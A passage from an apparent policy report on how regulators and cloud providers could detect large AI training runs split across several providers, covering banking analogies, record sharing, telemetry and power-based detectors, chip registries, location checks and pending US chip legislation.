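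Adding up all of a customer's leases avoids this difficulty, because the total does not depend on how much the replicas communicate. The outcome then depends entirely on identifying the customer.

### How banks handle split deposits

Many proposed remedies for compute structuring come from banking. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If one person deposits $4,000 at each of three branches on the same day, and the bank knows this, it must add the deposits together and report $12,000. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money was obtained legally.

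Each bank adds up only its own deposits. If the same person deposits $4,000 at each of three banks, none of them has to file a cash report. A central office in the US Treasury receives the reports and can compare them across banks, but it can't add up deposits that no bank reported. To help with this, banks also have to report suspicious behaviour, including patterns spread over many days. If compute providers reported only customers above the legal threshold, a central body for compute would likewise miss a customer who stayed below it at each provider.

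A bank that holds accounts for other banks knows even less about who is sending payments when those accounts are nested. A small foreign bank may send its customers' payments through a larger foreign bank that has an account in New York. The New York bank sees one very active customer, the larger bank. It can't tell whether a hundred payments came from a hundred people or from one, unless the banks further down the chain pass on the names. A cloud provider is in the same position when its customer is a broker whose own customers include other brokers.

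In some ways, the comparison makes detection look harder than it is. Cash can be split into any number of deposits, but a pooled run needs large blocks of closely connected chips, and those blocks have to exchange data for weeks. Cloud providers also have far fewer customers to examine than banks do. A provider can investigate the owners of a company that wants thousands of chips, much as banks do with their riskiest clients, but no bank can do that for everyone who deposits cash.

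In other respects, the bank has the easier job. It counts what the rule covers, whereas a provider counts chip-hours and has to infer that they went into one model. The bank also adds up only a single day's transactions, while a provider looking for a training run has to add up months of use, and over 18 months an ordinary company's use can also grow very large.

Banking rules also depend on institutions that cloud computing lacks. Banks have a legal duty to report suspected money laundering, a central office to report it to, and some protection from lawsuits when they share information about it. Most governments want to stop organised crime, but they don't agree on whether large training runs are a problem.

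### Sharing records without sharing secrets

A provider's report to the regulator could be quite short, listing a customer code, the type and number of chips, the site and the dates for each customer above some modest size. Seferis and Fist suggest using codes in place of legal names. The compute totals would be wrong unless each company had the same code at every provider, so somebody has to issue the codes, decide which subsidiaries belong together and require brokers to report codes for their own users.

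Egan and Heim had also planned to rely on billed chip-hours in their know-your-customer proposal, and said providers would have to work with each other and the government to limit evasion.

Even short reports raise privacy questions. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that it may be an unconstitutional search for the American government to compel access to users' data through their cloud provider, particularly if the users have encrypted it. That objection seems much weaker for a count of chips and hours, which includes nothing the customer stored or computed. It is stronger for the kind of register that Baker and colleagues describe, because checking declared work can require access to code, training data and model weights.

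*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that tools for verifying compute use could also give governments far-reaching control over AI chips. It suggests designing the tools to limit that control, for example by letting companies volunteer proof of what they did instead of letting a regulator monitor or control the chips remotely. Voluntary proof would help an honest developer clear its name, but a developer with something to hide would not offer any.

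Trade secrets are at risk even without access to code. A rival that knew how many chips a developer had rented, and when the leases ended, could estimate the size and release date of the developer's next model. For the more sensitive checks, Baker and colleagues propose computers that both sides have inspected. These would take in the developer's files and output only a small result, at minimum a yes or no on whether the developer complied. They present this as a goal for research and development.

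*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a more modest protection for ordinary records. Providers would keep the details to themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That could work for a run at one provider, but in a pooled run each provider may see nothing suspicious, so the grounds for suspicion appear only after somebody adds up the totals.

Competition law is the main objection to providers sharing records directly with each other. They compete for the same customers, and a shared list of names, volumes and contract dates could help them win each other's clients or keep prices high. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends a technical system for exchanging the information without revealing commercial details. Sending the records to a regulator instead would avoid much of the problem, as long as the regulator did not pass them on. Providers would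 probably still want a law requiring the reports, so that customers and competition authorities could not sue them for complying.

Sharing across borders is harder. The EU's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, and an American demand for records about European cloud customers could lead to the same dispute. One proposal is for providers to report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and for those governments to then exchange some of the information. Providers would have to agree on where a customer is based, which can be unclear for a company with subsidiaries in several countries.

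GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* suggests a less intrusive approach, in which the US Commerce Department could ask cloud companies twice a year how much compute customers in each region had contracted, and look for signs of structuring below the reporting thresholds. Regional totals would reveal much less about individual companies. They might show that demand was growing unusually fast in a region, but not whether one developer or a hundred were responsible.

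*Governing Through the Cloud* cites the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, as a model for a permanent system. A similar body for compute could agree on common records and help governments share them. Countries that make advanced chips could require participation as a condition of buying them. Some governments might still stay out to attract data centres, as others have used low taxes to attract business.

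The sum could still be useful if some providers did not report. If a developer split a run evenly among ten providers and nine reported, the regulator would see 90% of it. That would be enough to reveal a run well above the threshold, but not one just over it. The regulator could miss most of the run if the provider that did not report had enough capacity to host most of it.

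## Can a provider tell that a rented machine is training a model?

A provider can usually recognise training on its own chips within minutes, without reading the customer's code or data. In published tests, detectors identified well over 90% of undisguised training jobs from power draw and similar readings. But most training is legal, and if a customer splits a run across ten providers, each could detect its own part perfectly and still have no reason to connect it with the other nine.

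### What the provider can measure

Providers already measure a lot to bill customers and keep machines working. The table uses the categories in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which drew on six interviews with cloud companies. The table's last two columns are inferences from how the services work, and the details vary between providers.

| Measurement | Do providers collect it? | With bare-metal rental | With confidential computing |
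|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware ordered and rental time | Yes, for billing | Remains | Remains |
| Power use | Yes, for maintenance | Remains | Remains |
| Traffic between machines in the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Remains, at the provider's switches | Volume and timing remain |
| Traffic entering and leaving the cluster | Yes, and some bill for it | Remains | Volume and timing remain |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Depends largely on software the customer controls | Some readings may disappear |
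| Code, data and training settings | No | No | No, but the customer could prove selected facts |

In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole physical machine and runs its own operating system on it. The provider controls the power supply and the network but has no software between the customer and the chips. Confidential computing encrypts a job's memory so that even the provider can't read it. It might also help a regulator by letting a customer prove how much compute a job used without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated that use in commercial data centres.

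A broker's software causes a different problem. The provider still has all its measurements, but they describe the machines the broker leases rather than individual users' jobs. If the broker runs several users' jobs on one lease, the measurements combine them, and if it moves a job between leases, each lease's measurements cover only part of that job. The broker knows which job ran where, so it is better placed than the provider to classify the work.

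The crudest way to classify a workload is to look only at what the customer orders. A customer who wants tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network probably intends to train a large model. This test is of little use for an order of 300 chips, which could just as well run a chatbot.

### How training differs from other work

Serving a model requires only the forward pass, while training also requires a backward pass and a parameter update. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as many operations as serving, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes energy use a hard signal to suppress. But a provider doesn't know how much text a customer has processed, and a chip that trains on one million tokens could use about as much energy as one that serves three million.

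A snapshot of the chip's activity can't reliably distinguish training from other work either. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured the ratio of computation to data moved to and from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. A detector therefore has to follow the job over time and look for the cycle.

### Nine readings a second

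Nvidia's chips report their condition through a standard software interface. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these readings, taken once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and the rest of the machine. Collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the customer's work or expose its contents.

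The two researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 trained models, 352 served models and 185 did other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the software included measures to disguise the training.

Their detector uses random forests, each a collection of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. The detector calculates 166 statistics from a short stretch of readings, including averages, variability and signs of repetition. One forest classifies the work as AI or not, and another classifies AI work as training or not.

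| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over all runs, using 30 seconds of readings | 98.2% |
| Accuracy using 5 seconds of readings | 98.15% |
| Training correctly recognised | 98.9% |
| Other work wrongly flagged as training | 3.06% |
| Accuracy on a chip model the detector had not seen before | Over 99% |
| Disguised training across several chips, with an unfamiliar disguise | At least 99.6% detected |
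| Hardest disguises, also unfamiliar | 43–87% detected |

The researchers developed the disguises over five rounds, each time designing new ones to evade the current detector and then retraining it on them. Once the detector was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case. When the researchers held one family of disguises out of the training data, detection averaged 92.2%. For the hardest cases, they assumed that the customer had studied how the detector worked, which a provider can make less likely by keeping those details secret and changing them.

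These are good results for data that is so easy to collect, but the test conditions were narrow. The whole set took about 65 hours to record, so the average run lasted less than three minutes, and no run used more than eight chips. If ten providers split a 90-day run at the EU threshold, each provider's share would be 325 H100s, which would fill about 40 eight-chip machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger jobs to be easier to recognise because their chips communicate so much. This is plausible but untested on jobs that span several machines. Their dataset also lacks some of the most common cloud work, including chatbots serving many users at once and large data-processing jobs. The 3.06% figure could be quite different in a real data centre.

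The results also depend on readings that the customer hasn't tampered with. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the host operating system or the hardware. That assumption doesn't hold for bare-metal rentals, where the customer may control the software that reports the readings. The proposed remedy is for the chip to sign its readings so that nobody can alter or replay them. A provider can also measure something outside the customer's control.

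### A clamp on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 language models during training and serving, along with 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their detector classified the recordings as training, serving or non-AI activity with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data.

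The parameter update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed probably limits that step more than computation does, so the chip briefly draws less current. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises that were new to the detector. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of them and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

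A detector can also check whether a machine is doing the work the customer declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector from recordings of the current drawn by one H200 while it served a small language model or sat idle. The detector flags anything that doesn't match those recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, although it was built without any examples of training. When training began in the middle of declared work, the detector usually raised an alarm within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work that matched the declaration.

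One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if monitors on 3,250 chips each gave one every 8.8 hours, the provider would receive about 370 false alarms an hour. The provider would have to combine the signals from many chips before anyone looked at them.

The method also needs good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so the fault was obvious. If undeclared training gets into the reference, the monitor may miss later training without any warning. The provider can catch some of these faults by running a known training job and checking that the alarm sounds. This preparation might be worthwhile for a customer who serves one chatbot for a year, but it makes less sense for one who rents for a week and runs something different every day.

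In most research on power measurement, the inspector distrusts the data centre's operator and has to negotiate access to the building. Measurement is easier when the suspect is only a tenant, because the provider owns the building, can attach meters wherever it likes, and can keep the tenant away from them. If the provider is helping the tenant avoid detection, an outside inspector is still needed.

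### Listening for the rhythm of a building

Putting one meter on the supply to a whole building or a row of machines would be cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether that could work. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results. Power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Serving a model has no such shared cycle, because users' requests arrive at different times.

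A training job's rhythm drifts because one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole job. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles per second.

Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a tone as its pitch changes. The software cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping slices and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each slice. It then looks for the path through the slices with the highest score:

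$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\ldots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(k_j) - \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right]$$

Here N is the number of slices, k_j is the frequency step that the path passes through in slice j, and L_j(k_j) measures how far that frequency stands out from the others. The second sum applies a penalty, λ, for every step the path moves between slices. The frequency of a real training rhythm changes slowly and stands out in most slices, so its path scores well. Random fluctuations also contain strong frequencies, but these change abruptly from slice to slice, and the penalties lower the score. In one example without training, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

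With its threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The power meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A provider that logs power only once a minute would need different equipment or settings.

The team also tested eight ways to hide the rhythm, and only one hid a large share of the windows. Its two strongest versions compare as follows:

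| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 73% | 55% |
| Runs detected within one hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs detected within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs detected within one day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra compute needed for the same result | 93% | 267% |

The detection rates for longer periods come from a test that combines the windows. Each window gets a number that is above 1 if it looks unusually like training and below 1 if it looks ordinary. The software multiplies these numbers together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. The most suspicious window possible contributes a factor of about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise an alarm after ten minutes. A window that looks like the top 1% of ordinary ones contributes 5, so five of those are also enough. The test is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm on an honest building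 below 0.1%. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

If the 93% penalty held at full scale, a developer who needed 7 million H100 GPU-hours for a 10^25 FLOP run would need 13.5 million to reach the same quality. At the median on-demand price, that raises the bill from $27 million to $53 million. It also nearly doubles the usage in the providers' billing records, so hiding the run from the power meter would make it easier to find by compute accounting. However, the team measured this penalty on a model with only 30 million parameters.

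The study also used only simulated power data. The training part of the simulation rests on published measurements, but the team had to devise its own model of serving, and the 1% false-alarm rate depends on that model. Honest work with a regular rhythm can also cause false alarms. Requests that arrive at fixed intervals and a non-AI program with a training-like cycle each set off detectors of this kind in at least 97% of trials. The provider would have to learn which regular signals come from its own equipment and its ordinary customers. Batteries and other equipment that smooth a building's power demand could also hide the rhythm of training, so the meter should sit between that equipment and the chips.

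### One tenant among many

In the main simulation, the suspicious job accounted for 90% of the building's AI load at its peak. A pooled run would take up much less of a large site. For example, 325 H100s in a cluster of 24,000 are about 1.4% of the chips.

The simulated building also contained four small training runs, each with 1.25% of the peak load. They ran whether or not the main job was training, and the team set the alarm level with them present, so the detector counts training runs of that size as normal background. It would probably miss one provider's share of a pooled run if it were used the same way on a shared site.

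The study did test cases in which the main training run made up only a fifth of the load, and the detector flagged all of them. But the rest of the load consisted of smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, whose own rhythms may have helped trigger the detector. The result therefore doesn't show that a meter can detect one small training tenant among hundreds of chatbots.

A provider knows which customer has which machines, so it can avoid most of this problem by measuring each rack or row. This works less well if a customer's machines are scattered around the building or several tenants share a rack.

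In low-communication training, the chips inside a block still work together at every step, so the block should keep its rhythm. The detector could then find each block separately, although nobody has tested it on such a run. The rhythm is weak evidence of which blocks belong to the same run, because blocks with different chips would have different rhythms, and two unrelated customers using the same chips and software could have the same one.

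### Traffic between the pools

A provider could link the blocks through the updates they exchange, and Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to be large and regular enough to notice. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that frontier training will involve very little traffic with the outside world, and suggests using that to recognise it. A classifier built on that prediction would count a pooled run's updates as evidence against training, so providers would need to treat outside traffic as a separate clue.

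The amount of traffic depends on compression. Suppose a block trains a model with 100 billion parameters, compresses its updates 100-fold to 2 gigabytes, and exchanges them at Covenant-72B's pace of about 68 times a day. It would send 136 gigabytes a day, an average of about 13 Mbit/s. One backup of the same model's full training state, at 1.6 terabytes, is almost twelve times as large as that day's traffic. Without compression, the block would send 13.6 terabytes a day, which would be much harder to overlook.

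The regularity of data transfers may be more useful than their volume, but it takes time to observe. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Including the time the exchanges took, that is about 31 a day, so most five-minute observations would contain no exchange. The study adds that developers could probably make the pattern harder to recognise. Ordinary businesses also copy databases and send backups at fixed times, so a regular transfer isn't suspicious on its own.

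The best evidence would come from comparing two providers' logs. Replicas of the same model that use the same compression should send updates of about the same size. If two clusters at different companies repeatedly send similar amounts of data to the same outside address, a regulator has reason to ask whether they belong to one run. Either provider alone sees only a customer sending data to the internet. The shared address could still belong to a popular storage service, and the match would be less clear if the replicas worked at different speeds.

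### Short leases

A provider has plenty of time to recognise undisguised training during a short lease. Even a spot machine that lasts ten hours provides 120 five-minute windows, and the telemetry detector needs only a few seconds. Disguised training is harder to catch in a short lease. A quarter of the runs using version A in the table were still undetected after six hours. If the provider discards its results when each lease ends, it has to start gathering evidence again with the next one. It should keep the evidence across leases, which it can do only if it knows that they belong to the same customer.

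The provider should also keep the readings, because an investigator may not ask about a lease until the machines have been rented to someone else. Nine readings per second from each of 1,000 chips over 20 days take up only about 62 gigabytes, at four bytes per reading.

A classifier that detects training also misses some of the compute that the law counts. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at problems, and this looks like serving because it is the same operation. For INTELLECT-2, even a classifier that made no mistakes would have labelled only a fifth of the compute as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and serving may become harder to tell apart as methods change. If a customer does any large-scale training, a provider would do better to report all of that customer's chip-hours than only those the classifier labels as training.

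### A hundred thousand leases

Suppose providers check 100,000 leases, ten of which belong to one pooled training run. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the other leases will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so even if it catches all ten, only about one alarm in a hundred will be correct.

That calculation assumes one decision per lease. A detector with a 1% error rate for each five-minute window would make 5,760 decisions during a 20-day lease and raise about 58 false alarms on an honest customer. Regulators should therefore ask for error rates per lease or use a test that combines the windows.

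In practice, fewer than one in a hundred flagged leases would belong to the pooled run, because many other customers are training models too. In the next table, 30,000 of the 100,000 leases involve training, and the detector flags 96% of those and 1% of the rest. The table also shows what happens if the provider first narrows the search to the 1,000 largest leases, which include the ten from the pooled run. The lease counts are invented for illustration.

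| | All leases | Flagged | Large leases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the pooled run | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other training | 29,990 | 28,790 | 290 | 278 |
| Not training | 70,000 | 700 | 700 | 7 |
| Total | 100,000 | 29,500 | 1,000 | 295 |

About one in 3,000 flagged leases belongs to the pooled run, compared with about one in 30 flagged large leases. The providers or a regulator could plausibly ask 295 customers what they are training, but not 29,500.

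A more accurate classifier would hardly shorten the list of flagged leases, because nearly all the customers on it are training models. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the number of large leases flagged would fall from 295 to about 289. Finding the ten leases among them requires knowing who the customers are, what they say they are training, and which of their machines exchange data.

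## What evidence would exist outside the provider's records?

A developer that rents chips for a pooled run doesn't have to buy, ship or install any, so the run leaves far fewer physical traces than one on hidden hardware. But the developer's bank has a record of the payments, and some of the developer's employees know about the run. If the developer releases the model, outsiders can also estimate how much compute the training took.

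### Ways to find hidden hardware

Most of the published work on outside evidence assumes that the developer owns its chips. Rahman rates six countermeasures against a developer that trains on many small, undeclared sites:

| Countermeasure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
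| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, not test results. In the first row, he rejects a measure that he rates as highly effective against private actors. The high rating seems to reflect his simulator's results, in which cutting each site's connection from 100 Mbit/s to 10 raises the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But a government could only enforce such a cap by slowing ordinary households' connections too, and a developer with hundreds of thousands of dollars of chips at each site can easily pay for a fast line.

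Monitoring internet traffic fails to detect this training because each site needs less than 40 Mbit/s, which is below the average American household's upload speed.

A chip registry records who has each chip and when it changes hands. Rahman expects it to work well because distributed training wastes compute and so needs more chips than a central run. If the registry covers most of the world's chips, few are left for a hidden run. Reaching that coverage would take years because older chips may be unable to report their location, and a developer can mix old and new chips in one run.

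The memory threshold closes a gap in rules that define a cluster by its speed alone. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so they can hold a much bigger model. Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. He estimates this would cut the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion parameters to 91 billion and raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP model by about half.

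He expects little burden on anyone else, because a standard server falls well below the limit. That is no longer true of newer hardware. A server with eight B200s is as fast as about 18 H100s, so a university that bought just one would have to register it.

### What changes when the chips are rented

The registry would not reveal a pooled run on rented capacity, because it records where a chip is and who owns it, but not who is using it in a given week. Every chip in the run could be correctly registered. The memory threshold wouldn't help either, because the data centre housing a block of 325 H100s, which has 26,000 gigabytes of memory, would have to register anyway.

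A registry still helps indirectly. A regulator can use it to identify which companies have enough chips to host a block, and so whose customer records to ask for. It also supplies the total capacity that compute accounting has to explain.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to use the cloud instead, which would keep the hardware in a small number of large data centres. This makes chips easier to find, but it also moves more customers into the rental market, where identifying who is using a chip is harder than finding it. The policy would help against pooled runs only if providers also had to identify their users.

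### Following the payments

The table shows the estimated amount a developer would have paid by the time a run crossed each threshold, at the median on-demand H100 price of $3.92 per hour. The estimates are for a 90-day run split equally among ten providers, on weekly leases.

| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total rent | $27 million | $274 million |
| Rent to each provider | $2.7 million | $27 million |
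| Rent to each provider per month | $0.9 million | $9 million |
| Each of about 130 weekly invoices | $210,000 | $2.1 million |

If the developer pays all its providers from one account, its bank can see the total spending, which no provider can. The bank has little reason to add it up, though, because paying for cloud computing is legal and common. If the developer uses a broker, the bank sees only payments to the broker. Bank records are therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one.

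Tax records could be a better starting point in Europe. A company that sells services to a business in another EU country generally has to report the customer's VAT number and the value of the sales. Tax authorities could use these reports to add up some of a developer's purchases across providers. But the reports don't cover sales within one country or show what kind of service the customer bought, and tax secrecy rules may prevent the authorities from sharing them with an AI regulator.

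The larger run would be hard to leave out of a company's accounts, because few companies can spend $274 million without auditors and investors asking what they got for it. But a large technology company could easily absorb the smaller run's $27 million in its ordinary cloud budget.

Rahman argues that private companies in market economies could not easily hide purchases worth millions or billions of dollars, but chip smuggling gives some reason to doubt this. Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That is more than three times the rent for the smaller run. Investigators found these networks, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

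Investigators can also trace smuggled chips through shippers, warehouses and customs declarations. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, mapped the routes by which restricted chips reach China and the ownership structure behind an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. A customer who rents chips abroad imports nothing, so investigators have to rely on payments and contracts.

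### Checking where a chip is

Location checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that proves its identity, as described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If the answer takes time t to arrive and c is the speed of light, the distance d to the chip can be at most:

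$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, because an answer from there would take at least 29 milliseconds. A slow answer is less informative, since a busy network also causes delays.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on chips, says the checks can place a chip to within about 50 miles and need only a software update. That is precise enough to show that a chip hasn't gone to China, but several cloud companies may have data centres within the same 50 miles. It also isn't precise enough to distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia.

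Current chips can provide some of this evidence. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Reuters reported that Nvidia's software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. When Nvidia announced the service, it called it optional and said its chips contained no hardware tracking or kill switches.

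Fleet Intelligence relies on a program that the operator installs on each machine. The program sends Nvidia readings such as power, temperature and utilization, but can't change any settings. It also supports attestation, in which the chip signs a description of its firmware with a built-in key and Nvidia checks this against the correct version. Nvidia offers monitoring on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation only on the last two. H100s are Hopper chips, so Nvidia can monitor them but can't check their firmware in this way.

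On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there. The service covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about 1% of the world's stock. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or explained exactly how it will check locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It has not announced any penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

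The requirement may also give Nvidia activity readings from chips at many competing providers, which no single provider has. For detecting pooled runs, these readings may matter more than the location checks. Nvidia could in principle use them to look for training across providers, but it would still need the providers to say who rented which machines. Nvidia has presented the service as a tool for maintenance and export compliance, not for finding training runs.

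### Meters and licences inside the chip

Some proposals go further and would have chips count their own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but they are meant for finding faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest option against a dishonest user because people can access them through the firmware. Purpose-built meters could take up little space. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The obstacle is how long the meters would take to deploy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread, which would mean 2032 at the earliest if work began now.

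A meter would count the operations a chip performed, but wouldn't record which model they were for. If six customers rented the same chip in one year, the regulator would need the lease dates to know whose operations the meter had counted.

Another proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless somebody regularly renews its licence. A related mechanism would allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips. Rahman says this would directly block the communication between sites that DiLoCo needs. I doubt it would be enough by itself, because low-communication training was designed to work over slow connections.

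### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of location check on advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. This was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

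The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing from them in writing, but Nvidia's announcement in November makes his account more believable.

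The bill may require less than its name suggests. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signals from the chip and periodic audits of the site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that periodic audits give an operator time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in an earlier version, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

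The bill also says that it does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder the chip. Barnett wants chips to work only if they can prove where they are, since an owner could otherwise switch off the check, but the bill does not require this. It also applies only to chips sent or transferred abroad, so it would not cover capacity rented in the United States. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence package, is more relevant to rented chips. It has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.

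The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay successful whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines for export violations they report. It would also bar employers from retaliating and require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The Senate had passed the bill by late May 2026 and sent it to the House. It is not among the three chip measures that Eastland lists in the December defence package.

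### Who would know about the run?

Rahman rates whistleblowing highly against private actors because a developer with hundreds or thousands of hidden sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report the developer. He rates whistleblowing low against states because one country's programme can't easily reach or protect people who work for another government.

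Renting removes most of those potential witnesses. The technicians work for the cloud companies and see a customer whose machines need the same repairs as anyone else's. Only the developer's own engineers, managers and finance staff, and perhaps a few people at a broker, understand the whole run. A whistleblower programme would still be valuable, but it should no longer get a "high" rating just because the run is spread over many sites.

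Support staff at a provider might learn more than its technicians. If an engineer asks for help because a cluster keeps losing its connection to another company's cluster during training, the request is evidence of a pooled run. The support worker would need to know that the request could matter and have someone to report it to.

The proposed American rewards cover export violations, so they would apply to a Chinese developer that used restricted chips but not to an American or French one that failed to report a large run. If they were extended to the AI laws, their size would vary widely. A reward of 10–30% would be €1.5–4.5 million for a €15 million fine under the EU's AI Act, but $100,000–300,000 for California's maximum penalty of $1 million, which may not tempt an engineer who holds shares in the company.

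Whistleblowers would have more time to come forward under a strict treaty that slowed AI progress, since training runs could usefully last longer. Rahman estimates that at current rates of progress a run should last no more than about four and a half months, because a developer that started later with better chips, better software and more money would overtake it. Under a strict treaty, he puts the limit at about two years.

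### Visiting a rented cluster

A challenge inspection takes place at short notice. Rahman cites nuclear arms control as a precedent, where the United States and Russia could inspect each other's sites 18 times a year. He values inspections because evidence from one site can expose the others.

An inspector at a cloud data centre would find thousands of identical machines and would need the provider's records to know which ones to examine. Those machines may have a new tenant by the following week. But if the inspector arrives while the lease is running, even a single block may hold a copy of the model, and its connections may lead to the synchroniser and from there to the other providers.

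Regulators would have to act at several providers at once, because decoupled training can continue after losing a block, and stopping one lease would warn the developer without ending the run. The providers would also need legal authority to preserve a customer's data, and preserving data is much more intrusive than counting GPU-hours. An inspection makes sense only after payments, usage records or a tip have narrowed the search.

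### After the developer releases the model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters. They can then use the 6ND formula, which estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, to calculate how many tokens would put the model over a threshold. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens. The token count can't be read from the weights, so a regulator would have to ask the developer or compare the model with others of the same size.

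A model's performance gives only a rough estimate of its training compute. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A new model that matches a year-old 10^25 FLOP model might therefore have taken between 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The estimate is even less certain if the developer only sells access to the model, because outsiders can't count its parameters.

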